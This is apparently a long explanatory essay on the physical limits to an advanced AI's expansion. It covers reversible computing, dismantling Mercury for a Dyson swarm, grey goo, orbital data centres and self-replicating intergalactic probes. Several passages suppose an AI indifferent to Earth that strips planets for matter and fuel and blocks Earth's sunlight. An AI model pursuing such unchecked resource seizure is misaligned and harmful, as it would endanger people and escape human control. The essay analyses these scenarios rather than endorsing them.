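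The Landauer limit applies only to lost information, so a computer that never lost any could avoid it. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs, are enough for any computation. One such operation, the Toffoli gate, takes in three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which don't change. Leftover bits like these pile up during the calculation. At the end, the computer copies its answer into blank memory, then runs every step backwards, which returns the leftovers to their starting values without erasing them.

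Reversible computing saves energy but takes more time and hardware. *RENESIS* (2026) presents a program that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and compares the energy they recover with their extra lines, leftover outputs and backward steps. Reversible circuits also have to run more slowly to lose less energy.

The most promising hardware is superconducting. Gurses cites a measurement of 1.4 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules per switching element at 4.2 K, about half the Landauer limit for room temperature. But a large helium plant uses about 230 watts to remove each watt of heat at that temperature, which brings the total energy to over 100 times the room-temperature limit. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (2025) models similar circuits and puts dissipation across a chip at about seven times the Landauer limit when the devices don't match perfectly. A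 machine far from the Sun could do without the refrigerator. By Garrett's figures, niobium would be cold enough to superconduct at about 900 times Earth's distance.

Even a perfect reversible computer would have to deal with errors. If stray heat flips a bit, the machine can find the bit and flip it back, but it then holds a record of which bit went wrong. Running the program backwards won't remove that record, because the program did not produce it. Eventually the memory fills with such records and the machine has to erase them, which takes *kT* ln 2 joules per bit. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) likewise finds that idealised reversible machines can approach zero energy loss in their logic but not when they reset their memory.

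How much this matters depends on the error rate. If one operation in ten billion needed a correction that erased one bit, the Sun's power at 300 K would support 1.3 × 10<sup>57</sup> reversible operations per second, ten billion times as many as before. The Landauer limit therefore restricts how fast an AI can erase errors and overwrite old memories, but it doesn't put a fixed ceiling on how much the AI could think. Physics seems to permit such a machine, but nobody has built a reversible computer that comes near these numbers. Reversible computers are also slow, which may cancel much of the gain for an AI that needs answers soon.

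### Why energy usually runs out before matter

If ordinary matter computed at Lloyd's rate of 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second per kilogram and every operation erased a bit, 13,000 tonnes of it would need the Sun's entire power output at 300 K. No one could cool so small an object while it used that much power. Most of the material in a Dyson swarm would have to be used for collecting energy and getting rid of heat, and only a tiny part for processors.

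Better fuel would make little difference. Gurses compares the share of a fuel's mass that different processes release as energy. Burning hydrogen in oxygen releases less than a billionth, and fusing hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, releases 0.7 percent. Matter that spirals into a black hole heats up and radiates before it falls in, releasing 5.7 percent if the hole does not spin and 32 percent if the hole spins as fast as infalling matter can make it.

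A one-kilogram computer running at Lloyd's rate would draw 2.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> watts at 300 K. A fusion plant would have to consume 45 tonnes of hydrogen every second to supply that power, and a fast-spinning black hole would need about one tonne. Even a process that turned mass entirely into energy would use more than 300 kilograms a second.

Black holes could still offer a way to get more energy from matter. If 32 percent of the mass falling in became energy, a black hole swallowing 13 million tonnes a second would match the power output of the Sun, which fuses about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen a second. Jupiter could fuel it for some 4.5 billion years, so an AI might value the planet more as fuel than as building material. However, the solar system has no known black hole. Baghram suggests that advanced civilisations could use small ones left over from the early universe, but nobody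 has yet observed one. Generating more power would also require a proportionally larger radiator to shed the heat at the same temperature.

An AI that wants memory more than processing is limited more by mass than by energy. Stable matter can store a bit without using energy, but every bit takes up some atoms. At one bit per atom, the Earth would hold 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits by Gurses's estimate. If writing each bit took the minimum energy needed to erase one at 300 K, the Sun's output could fill that memory in about 18 minutes. An AI that only wanted to record digits of pi would have to compute them first, which takes longer, but it could well use up the planets' matter long before it used up the Sun's energy.

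## How quickly could a solar system be taken apart?

To use a planet's matter, an AI first has to lift it out of the planet's gravity. The energy this takes is called the planet's binding energy. Mercury's is 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules, which the Sun gives off in about 79 minutes. Earth's is more than a hundred times larger, or about a week of the Sun's output. Jupiter's, by Dyson's estimate, is 800 years of the Sun's output. An AI could shorten that time by fusing some of Jupiter's hydrogen, and less than a hundred-thousandth of the planet's mass would be enough. The Sun gives off plenty of energy for taking apart the rocky planets, but at the start the AI would have almost no equipment to collect it.

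### Mercury in 31 years

Armstrong and Sandberg begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power machines that dig up rock and fling it into space, where factories turn half of it into solar collectors. The collectors orbit the Sun at about Mercury's distance and beam power back to the mine, which can then lift more rock. They would be thin mirrors that focus sunlight onto heat engines. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. But Armstrong and Sandberg think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, supported by stiff struts, would be enough.

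"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that a third of the sunlight hitting the solar collectors reaches the mine on Mercury as usable power. A tenth of that power lifts material into space, at about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest goes into refining or is lost. The paper also assumes that processing a batch of material and placing it in orbit takes five years.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first array delivers three gigawatts. It uses 300 megawatts of this to lift 33 kilograms of material a second. In less than three days it has lifted enough to double its own area, but the new collectors don't start working for five years. Over the following five years they arrive steadily and add about 670 square kilometres. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last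 four years. The final batch would presumably need another five years to reach its orbit.

The time required therefore depends on how quickly the swarm grows, not on the energy needed. The first array alone would need 190 trillion years to lift the whole planet, but the finished swarm could supply the energy in under two days, even though only one joule of sunlight in 30 goes into lifting. Armstrong and Sandberg say the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works, and this is true of most details. Starting with a tenth as many panels would add only about two years. The five-year delay matters far more, and they chose it as a cautious round number rather than deriving it from a factory design.

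### How long is a doubling?

Going from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings. If the swarm is complete after 36 years, each doubling takes about eight months on average. The five-year delay is separate from this doubling time. If each doubling took five years, the project would take almost three centuries.

The physicist Damon Binder has tried to calculate a doubling time instead of assuming one. With present-day techniques and free labour, an economy that copies itself could double roughly once a year, according to *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview with Binder by Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* (Binder, 2026) considers how much faster growth could be if engineers designed the power supply for speed. The analysis covers solar power on Earth and depends on the energy payback time, which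 is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. An industry that runs on solar panels can't grow faster than its panels replace that energy. Today's panels take about a year to do so, and most of their mass is there to make them last for decades.

Binder's panel lasts one year. It is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, with two light-absorbing layers of half a micrometre each, and robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. With batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system generates as much energy as it took to build in about 10 days. When the system grows quickly, the energy used to build each factory is spread over less output, because the factory has had little time to produce. Once the factories and the time needed to build them are included, the system could double every 16 days. Transport and other delays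 would slow it further, but across four versions of the design the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with a 12-day delay at each link of the supply chain.

| Doubling time | From one square kilometre to a full swarm |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 276 years |
| 1 year | 55 years |
| 8 months (Armstrong and Sandberg, on average) | about 36 years |
| 1 month | 4.6 years |
| 10 days | 1.5 years |

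The last rows are too optimistic for Mercury. An object at Mercury's distance takes 88 days to circle the Sun, so carrying material to the far side of the Sun could take longer than several ten-day doublings. Growth would then depend on how fast the material travels.

Some of Binder's costs would be lower in space. Panels in orbit need no batteries for the night, and lifting such a thin film off Mercury would add only about a fifth to the energy needed to make it. But the film is mostly plastic, and Mercury has no oil or coal to make it from. Panels that wear out in a year suit a growing industry, but once the swarm was finished, the AI would have to replace every panel every year.

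Binder's doubling time of weeks is better supported than a guess, but it sets an upper limit on how fast energy production could grow and doesn't yet apply to a whole industry. Computer chips, robots and vehicles have longer supply chains, which Binder expects might slow growth more but finds harder to calculate. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI could think of no other public analysis of this kind. Binder, like Armstrong and Sandberg, used to work at the Future of Humanity Institute.

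### Heat, metals and missing parts

Waste heat is a serious problem for the 31-year schedule. If nearly all of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four years, the project uses about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> watts during those years, and nine-tenths of it goes into refining and losses. If all of that nine-tenths became heat on the planet, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 13,000 K to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Most of the refining would therefore have to happen in space. Radiators at 1,000 K would need about 30,000 times Mercury's surface area, which is less than 0.01 percent of the area of the finished swarm. The launchers would be easier to cool, because the outgoing rock could carry heat away. If they wasted 1 percent of the lifting energy, each kilogram of rock would leave about 100 degrees warmer.

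Mercury's core is another source of heat. Armstrong and Sandberg worry about how to cool it during the work but suggest that machines might use its heat for power. They also point out that the core holds more iron than the surface, so the first collectors might have to use much less iron than later ones.

Some designs need scarcer elements. Binder compares the materials in a solar power system with known reserves on Earth and finds that caesium and iodine run short at around 100 trillion watts, about five times humanity's present energy use. Tin runs short at around ten times that level, and copper only once panels cover most of the land. Iodine could also come from seawater, and other panels could do without caesium. On Mercury, iron mirrors and heat engines would avoid much of the problem but would need more material per square metre.

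The finished swarm would also be crowded. If each collector covered a square kilometre, the swarm would contain about 42 quadrillion. Two collectors that circle the Sun at the same distance but in different planes cross each other's path twice in every orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg don't see this as a major difficulty, because suitable patterns of orbits exist and each collector would have plenty of energy for small corrections. But one collision could produce fragments that hit other collectors, so almost all of them would have to keep steering correctly for as long as the swarm lasted.

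The hardest requirement may be that the factories copy all of their own parts. If they could make all but a millionth of each collector's mass, with the missing part perhaps a chip, Earth would still have to send 165 trillion tonnes of chips. Machines also wear out. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect that a real replicator would age or suffer damage after some number of copies, or eventually switch to other work. These losses lengthen each doubling, but growth continues as long as the average machine makes more than one working copy before it fails. Missing parts are worse because they limit growth to the rate at which someone else can supply them.

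### Grey goo

Tiny self-copying machines that feed on living things wouldn't need mines or factories. Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that such machines could spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere in days, a scenario known as "grey goo". Freitas (2000) calculated in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* that if a machine of 70 million atoms copied itself every 100 seconds and nothing got in its way, its descendants could use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours.

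Freitas estimates that machines drifting on the wind from a single release site would need about a month to get around the world, although a million well-spaced sites would cut this to 40 minutes. Waiting for sulphur, the scarcest element relative to what existing designs need, could also make each copy take up to 41 times as long to build.

Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines releases about 100 megajoules of heat, and calculates that the machines would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed Earth by only 4 °C. If they let the planet reach the boiling point of water, their last doubling alone would take about 12 days. Freitas concludes that people could detect the machines early and destroy them with defensive ones.

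Others disputed both parts of this conclusion. On a mailing list, McCluskey (2000) questioned whether the heat would hold the machines back. Yudkowsky (2000), a writer on AI risk, agreed with another critic that a defence able to check every cell on the planet would need far more advanced technology than the goo itself. Freitas's time limit also depends on the machines using inefficient chemistry. Machines that released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram could complete the last doubling in about 17 minutes without boiling any water, though nobody has a design for such machines.

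Even successful grey goo would consume only the living surface of a planet, because ordinary rock contains very little energy that such machines could use. The rock's natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while Freitas's machines would need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. To take Earth apart, an AI would have to bring in power from outside or generate it by fusion.

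Any industry that did this on Earth's surface would face a heat limit too. Freitas's simple energy balance, which leaves out the greenhouse effect, implies that about 10<sup>16</sup> watts of extra heat would warm the planet by 4 °C. That is roughly 500 times humanity's present energy use, and an industry that started at today's level and doubled every month could grow that much in nine months. An AI that wanted to keep growing without overheating Earth would have to move into space quite early.

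### Sunlight on Earth

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would hide the Sun from Earth. If the swarm radiated all its captured energy as heat, it would shine in the infrared at about 630 K. Earth might then receive about as much power as before, but plants can't photosynthesise with infrared light. If the AI sent the energy somewhere else, for instance to launch probes, Earth would also get colder. According to Freitas's energy balance, losing a tenth of the incoming power would cool the planet by about 7 °C, and losing half would cool it by 45 °C.

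Most of the dimming would come near the end. With a doubling time of eight months, a swarm that blocks 1 percent of the sunlight would block nearly all of it about four and a half years later. With a doubling time of one month, the same increase would take less than seven months.

A cooler swarm, such as the 300 K swarm at 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun, could lie outside Earth's orbit. Earth would keep its daylight but would also receive heat from the swarm on every side. If the inner faces of the collectors radiated freely at 300 K, the same kind of balance gives Earth an average temperature of about 60 °C, not counting any greenhouse effect. To avoid this, a builder could coat the inner faces with a material that emits little heat.

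The builder could also leave a gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance so that Earth kept its sunlight. Because the Sun is much wider than Earth, the gap would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across for light from the whole Sun to reach all of Earth. That is about one part in 70,000 of the swarm's area. The collectors would circle the Sun faster than Earth does, so they would have to turn edge-on as they passed through the gap. This would require only a small sacrifice, though an AI indifferent to Earth would not make it.

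### Computers in orbit in late 2026

Companies have started putting AI computers into Earth orbit, where sunlight is stronger and, in the right orbits, almost constant. In January 2026 the rocket company SpaceX applied to the US regulator, the FCC, to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. SpaceX described the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (quoted in FCC 2026). A Kardashev II civilization uses the full power of its star.

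The FCC approved the plan, called Starmind, on 25 November. According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across and generate up to 250 kilowatts. Its 110 square metres of double-sided radiators would have to run at about 100 °C to shed that power as heat.

The approval is limited to backup radio links, and SpaceX must submit more documents before it can use some of the planned orbits, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040. About 17,000 satellites operate today. The Los Angeles Times reported in *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) that Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed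 the application, partly because of the risk of collisions. SpaceX promised to test each satellite at a lower altitude before raising it to its final orbit.

No Starmind satellite has flown yet. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, expects the first to fly in 2027. SpaceX's share prospectus, cited by CBS News in *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*, gives 2028 as the earliest date for deployment. SpaceX aims to launch its new Starship rocket 30 times a day by 2030. Its record for a year is 165 launches, all with the smaller Falcon 9.

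The computers launched into space so far are small. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a spacecraft with a single Nvidia H100, a chip used in data centres on Earth. On 1 October 2026 Google launched the first prototype of its Project Suncatcher, a satellite the size of a refrigerator with four AI chips. The chips run for 15 minutes at a time to avoid overheating, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links between them. Starcloud aims for 88,000 satellites and 20 gigawatts, and has raised $450 million so far, according to CNA's *Orbital data center startup Starcloud valued at $2.3 billion in latest funding*.

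Launch is the main expense of putting data centres in orbit. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* estimates that launch prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, at which point launching and running an orbital data centre could cost about as much as the energy for one on the ground. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* (2026) puts today's price at $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, while Cybernews' *Google AI chips in space face a launch cost test* puts it at about $3,600. Travis Beals, who leads Google's Suncatcher project, doesn't expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on Earth within five years. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* also treats the launch price as decisive, but sets the target closer to $100 per kilogram and suggests that cooling may not be a major problem.

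If all million Starmind satellites ran at peak power, they would generate 250 gigawatts. The Sun's output is about 1.5 quadrillion times as much, so Starmind's would have to double about 50 times to match it. Suncatcher's prototype, with solar arrays of about one kilowatt, would need 78 doublings. Yet the plan for Mercury starts with only three gigawatts, which about 12,000 Starmind satellites could generate. Those satellites could not copy themselves, so every further one would have to come from a factory on Earth.

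## How would machines cross between stars and galaxies?

A finished Dyson swarm could launch spacecraft out of the Milky Way at a large fraction of the speed of light. Stopping them is harder because each probe has to carry the equipment that slows it down, whereas the launch equipment can stay behind. The probe has to lose nearly all its speed before it can land on an asteroid and copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg worked through such a flight from launch to landing.

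They chose 30 grams for their replicator by judgement rather than by adding up the masses of its parts. They start from the smallest acorns, which weigh about one gram, and add mass for an AI, manipulator arms and tools to extract metals from rock. The blueprints and the AI's data would weigh only a few grams. Freitas's 500-tonne design, their upper bound, would need 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it collects fusion fuel slowly.

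Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, estimate that a small probe built with existing technology could copy only about 70 percent of its own mass and would bring its microchips from Earth.

### Braking with a rocket

A rocket brakes by throwing mass forwards, and it has to carry that mass until it needs it. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change in speed:

Δ*v* = *c* tanh[(*u*/*c*) ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)]

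Here *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the mass before braking and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the mass that arrives. The function tanh never exceeds 1, so no amount of fuel can change the speed by more than *c*. The mass needed at launch grows exponentially as the exhaust gets slower.

Armstrong and Sandberg put the exhaust speed of a rocket at 0.04c for nuclear fission, 0.084c for fusion and 0.57c for antimatter, which turns into energy when it meets ordinary matter. To stop from 0.8c, a fusion rocket must be about 450,000 times as heavy as its payload when it starts braking. For a 30-gram replicator, the rocket would have a mass of 13.6 tonnes.

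| Braking from | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 79 grams | 20 kg | 31 tonnes |
| 0.8c | 208 grams | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 0.99c | 3.2 kg | 1.3 billion tonnes | more than Jupiter |

They choose one speed for each fuel and round the mass up to 35 tonnes for fission at 0.5c, 15 tonnes for fusion at 0.8c and 5 kilograms for antimatter at 0.99c.

These masses are very sensitive to the exhaust speed. Armstrong and Sandberg call fission efficiency perhaps the weakest of their supposedly conservative assumptions. They assume that a rocket could use 90 percent of the available energy, while current reactor designs could reach a little over 50 percent. At 50 percent, the 31-tonne probe would weigh about 3,400 tonnes. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass*, a critique of the paper, points out that halving the exhaust speed would require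 about a million times as much fuel. It also questions whether a rocket could turn almost all the energy of fission into motion. A fission-fragment rocket might do so by expelling the pieces of split atoms at 3 to 5 percent of light speed, but nobody has built one.

Fusion exhaust might also be faster than this design assumes. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) uses a speed of 0.119c, which would cut the probe's mass from 13.6 tonnes to about 300 kilograms.

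The probe might also avoid the rocket equation by braking with a magnetic sail, which pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field. Armstrong and Sandberg leave this out to keep their assumptions conservative. *Decelerating*, a follow-up post by one of them, mentions scooping up interstellar dust and using the gravity of stars.

The expansion of space could also help slow a probe. A coasting probe gradually slows relative to the galaxies around it, so it might reach a very distant one with little speed left. Armstrong and Sandberg give such a probe a mass of one kilogram, with just enough fuel to steer. This method would not work for nearby galaxies, and a slower arrival would mean a longer journey.

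### Dust and gas

At 0.99c, a speck of dust is dangerous. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the probe can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, roughly a grenade blast, and repair the damage. An object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 0.99c, γ is about 7.1, so a grain a hundredth of a millimetre across carries about 800 kilojoules.

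The average number of dangerous hits is *dA*ρ, where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. The chance of escaping them all is *e*<sup>−*dA*ρ</sup>, so on average one probe in *e*<sup>*dA*ρ</sup> survives. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a cross-section of one square centimetre and 2.8 × 10<sup>−28</sup> dangerous grains per cubic centimetre. For the most distant galaxies, about one probe in 31 survives, so they plan for 40 per galaxy. At 0.8c and 0.5c, the journeys are shorter and only larger, rarer grains are dangerous. On average, fewer than two probes are then needed for one to survive, so they plan for two per galaxy.

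They overstate the odds when they write that 40 probes would guarantee an arrival. If each probe has a 1 in 31 chance of arriving, there is about a 27 percent chance that all 40 will fail. To be 99 percent sure of reaching each of the most distant galaxies, the sender would need about 140 probes per galaxy. That would multiply the energy for those launches by three and a half, which matters little if the original amount is small.

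The dust density is uncertain. Armstrong and Sandberg think they overestimated it, because most models contain no grains larger than about a thousandth of a millimetre. But Sandberg later cited evidence that large grains might be more common than expected.

A cross-section of one square centimetre is also hard to believe for the heavier probes. A 15-tonne probe as dense as water would have to be a needle 150 kilometres long. But heavier probes can survive harder impacts. Sandberg sets the limit at the energy needed to break all the probe's chemical bonds, which is at most 66 megajoules per kilogram. By that generous standard, a 15-tonne probe travelling at 0.8c could survive hitting a 16-milligram grain, over a million times as heavy as a grain that hits with the energy of a grenade. If large grains are as rare as the 2013 paper assumes, a shorter probe with a front one square metre in area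 would be safer than the needle.

Gas delivers its energy more steadily. Sandberg calculates that a probe travelling at 0.86c inside a galaxy would meet protons carrying 46 kilowatts per square metre, over 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997c, while a narrow one-metre rod with a front of one square centimetre could go even closer to light speed. Centauri Dreams' *Deep Time* (2014) quotes Fogg's conclusion that dust and hydrogen would rule out intergalactic travel extremely close to *c*, whatever the engine.

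The space between galaxies is much emptier than the space between stars. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that the Milky Way may contain too much matter for launches straight from the Sun, and suggest a few staging points a few thousand parsecs (roughly 10,000 light-years) outside it.

### Six hours of sunlight

At 0.8c, the Lorentz factor γ is 5/3, so a 15-tonne fusion probe has 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules of kinetic energy, about as much energy as humanity uses in 18 months. Armstrong and Sandberg count 762 million galaxies within reach at this speed. Sending two probes to each would take 1.52 billion probes, with a total kinetic energy of 1.37 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules. That is about three-quarters of the energy needed to pull Mercury apart against its own gravity.

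Like the swarm that dismantled Mercury, this one turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power. The launchers pass half of that to the probes, which therefore receive a sixth of the Sun's output, or 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> watts. Dividing the energy the probes need by this power gives about 21,600 seconds, the six hours in the paper's title.

| Brakes | Speed | Probes | Time with a 30-gram replicator | Time with a 500-tonne replicator |
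|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 1.5 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 0.99c | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The antimatter row includes the energy needed to make the fuel, but it assumes that making antimatter wastes no more energy than launching does. No existing method is close to that efficient. The last row assumes that no probe needs a rocket, even for nearby galaxies. Each of those one-kilogram probes carries 5.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> joules of kinetic energy. The figure printed in the paper is ten times too high, but the launch time is calculated correctly.

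The six-hour figure measures the energy needed. Launching the probes that quickly would be unrealistic, since it would mean sending out 70,000 every second. An AI that used a thousandth of the Sun's output could finish in 250 days. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching the probes with coilguns, which push a projectile along a line of electromagnets. A coilgun that accelerated probes at 40,000 times Earth's gravity would have to be about as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun to bring them to 80% of the speed of light. They mention lasers and particle beams as ways to avoid such a long barrel.

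The replicator's mass matters more than any of this. With a 500-tonne replicator, each fusion probe would weigh 250 million tonnes, and launching them all would take the swarm's whole output for 11,400 years. That is still brief compared with the journey, but launching them with only a few hours of spare power would require a very small replicator.

### One long flight or many short ones

Once a probe is coasting, it needs no extra energy to travel farther. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore propose sending probes directly to every reachable galaxy rather than from one galaxy to the next. Each replicator that arrives would build its own Dyson swarm and launch probes to the stars around it. Two or three generations of replicators would be enough to reach nearly every star.

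Hopping lets a probe regain the speed it has lost to the expansion of space. Sandberg reports that a probe that stopped every billion years and relaunched at 0.5c could travel 86 percent farther than one that only coasted. At 0.8c the gain is 60 percent, and for probes very close to light speed it is small. Slower probes should therefore make a few long hops, while the fastest might as well go straight to their targets. Sending probes only to clusters of galaxies, and spreading out from there, could also cut the launch energy by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

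The blog post *Relativistic Colonization* proposes a third method, in which probes collect material and copy themselves without stopping. A single probe landing in a galaxy the size of the Milky Way needs perhaps 50,000 years to spread through it. A fleet that multiplied on the way could arrive everywhere in the galaxy at once, so it might claim most of the stars even if it set out 10,000 years later.

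A commenter on the post pointed out that the fleet would have to accelerate everything it collected to its own speed. The fleet would also gain little by going faster than 0.99c, since raising the speed to 0.999c takes three and a half times the energy and saves less than 1 percent of the travel time. The post's author accepted the first point but thought that probes could stop rarely enough to average more than 0.9c. The author fears that if competing fleets traveled this way, they would burn much of the universe's matter as fuel.

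### The fastest plan and the richest rival

Sandberg calculates how fast probes could go if their builders could turn matter into energy perfectly. If the builders make a fraction *f* of their mass into probes and use the rest as energy, the probes travel at *c*√(1 − *f*²). Using half the mass for probes gives 0.87*c*, and using a tenth gives 0.995*c*.

To reach every destination as early as possible, the builders should make all the probes arrive at the same time. They could launch probes to nearby destinations more slowly and use the saved energy to speed up those with farther to go. If the most distant probes travel at nearly the speed of light, this plan puts about 27 percent of the mass into probes. Using the mass of a solar system, most of it from the Sun, the builders could send more than 5,000 tonnes towards every star in the reachable universe.

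These are upper limits, since fusion releases less than 1 percent of its fuel's mass as energy. Braking would also use up much of the mass the builders sent. Even a perfect rocket, with light as its exhaust, would have to weigh nearly 20 times its payload to stop from 0.995c.

Suppose two groups leave the same place at the same time and want the same galaxies. If each can see what the other is doing, Sandberg finds that the one with more resources wins them all, because it can send an equally heavy probe to every target and make it go faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but its rival would see this and could do the same, so secrecy helps the weaker side. If dust limits both to the same top speed, extra energy no longer helps, and who gets each galaxy depends on whose probe happens to survive.

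The poorer group could also become richer on the way. In Sandberg's example, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources heads for a target 200 light-years away at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. Its rival can manage only 0.55c, which would take 361 years. But if the rival first collects resources from nearby stars, it can make the final trip much faster and arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it has to spend between 7 and 40 years collecting, and the richer group has to ignore those stars.

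Waiting for better technology can also be worthwhile. On a trip of a billion light-years at close to *c*, a probe that is faster by one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. An AI with no rivals would have good reason to perfect its probes before launching any.

All of this assumes that the first to arrive keeps what it claims. Sandberg argues that defenders could destroy their resources before an invader took them, leaving none for the invader. He notes that this would not deter an invader that wanted something other than resources.

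### Parts that have to last

Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, reached one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* reports that engineers had found four days earlier that it was no longer returning scientific data. A probe travelling to the Andromeda galaxy at 0.8c would have to last about three million years, and one bound for the most distant targets would have to last billions. Relativity helps fast probes somewhat, since time aboard passes about seven times more slowly at 0.99c.

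Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if the contents of a probe can stay inert between stars, they can probably do so between galaxies. But their probe must also repair dust damage, so it can't be completely inert: it needs power and at least some working parts throughout the journey. This may be the least supported part of the design, because nobody has run a complex machine for even a ten-thousandth of the time required.

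The fuel also has to last. The paper's fusion figure is for deuterium and tritium, but half of any tritium decays in about 12 years. The probe could instead use deuterium and helium-3, which are stable and release slightly more energy. Uranium-235, the fission fuel, loses half its atoms every 700 million years, so only about 14 percent would remain after two billion years. A probe could carry longer-lived uranium-238 and turn it into plutonium near the end, but that would require a working reactor.

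### The fastest spacecraft so far

NASA's Parker Solar Probe reaches a record 687,000 kilometres an hour as it swings close to the Sun (NASA, 2025). That is 0.064 percent of the speed of light. The slowest of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would have to travel almost 800 times as fast.

The best-known attempt to close this gap is Breakthrough Starshot, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016. Lasers on the ground would shine 100 gigawatts of light on a thin sail, accelerating a craft weighing a few grams to 0.2c in about ten minutes. It would fly past Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, about 20 years later.

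The project is on hold. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* describes it as abandoned and cites physicist Philip Lubin's estimate that it spent about $4.5 million of a promised $100 million. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, replies that it paused in 2024 after completing its first phase and that it spent $25 million. Benford has a stake in the argument, having led the project's sail team for several years, but concedes that the solutions exist only as concepts and still need experiments. Lubin expects an actual mission to take 30 to 50 years of very hard work.

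The laser is the part of the design furthest from present technology. Benford (2026) says in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* that it is about five orders of magnitude beyond present laser arrays in size and power. The design would combine 100 million small lasers into one beam, while researchers have so far combined tens in the laboratory. Prices would also have to fall a hundredfold or more. An AI with a Dyson swarm would have little trouble with the power or the cost, but it would still need a sail that could survive the beam.

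Work on sails is further along. SciTechDaily's *From Sci-Fi to Reality* reports that a team at the California Institute of Technology measured the push of laser light on a tethered sail 0.04 millimetres wide. *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that another group has made a reflective sheet 60 millimetres square and 200 nanometres thick. *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* (Williams, 2026) reports that engineering students at Cornell have put small free-flying sails into orbit.

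In *Experimental demonstration of corrugated nanolaminate films as reflective light sails* (2025), Campbell, Kumar and colleagues describe making a film that weighs 0.7 grams per square metre and reflects more than half the laser light. They calculate that a one-gram sail made from it could pull a one-gram payload to 20 percent of the speed of light in seven minutes. But the sail would overheat if it absorbed more than about a billionth of the light, and their measurements show only that the film absorbs less than 4 percent. They find that none of the sails they compared, including their own, could yet survive the beam.

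Big Think warns that collisions with interstellar particles could destroy these craft too. Benford cites studies in which gas and dust pass through such a thin sail almost harmlessly, so that only the payload needs protection, and adds that the craft could fly edge-on. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Hidden Physics Complicating Interstellar Lightsails*, reports a calculation by Chao Shen and Jiaze Li that light itself would exert a drag on sails moving at a significant fraction of light speed.

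Starshot's craft would also be much too small to carry the rockets in Armstrong and Sandberg's design. Starshot's laser would need 285 years to bring a 15-tonne fusion probe to 0.8c, even if it could transfer all its energy to the probe. Benford suggests a second laser at Mars could slow down sails sent there from Earth, but the first probe to reach another star would have no such laser to slow it down.

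## How much of the universe can be reached at all?

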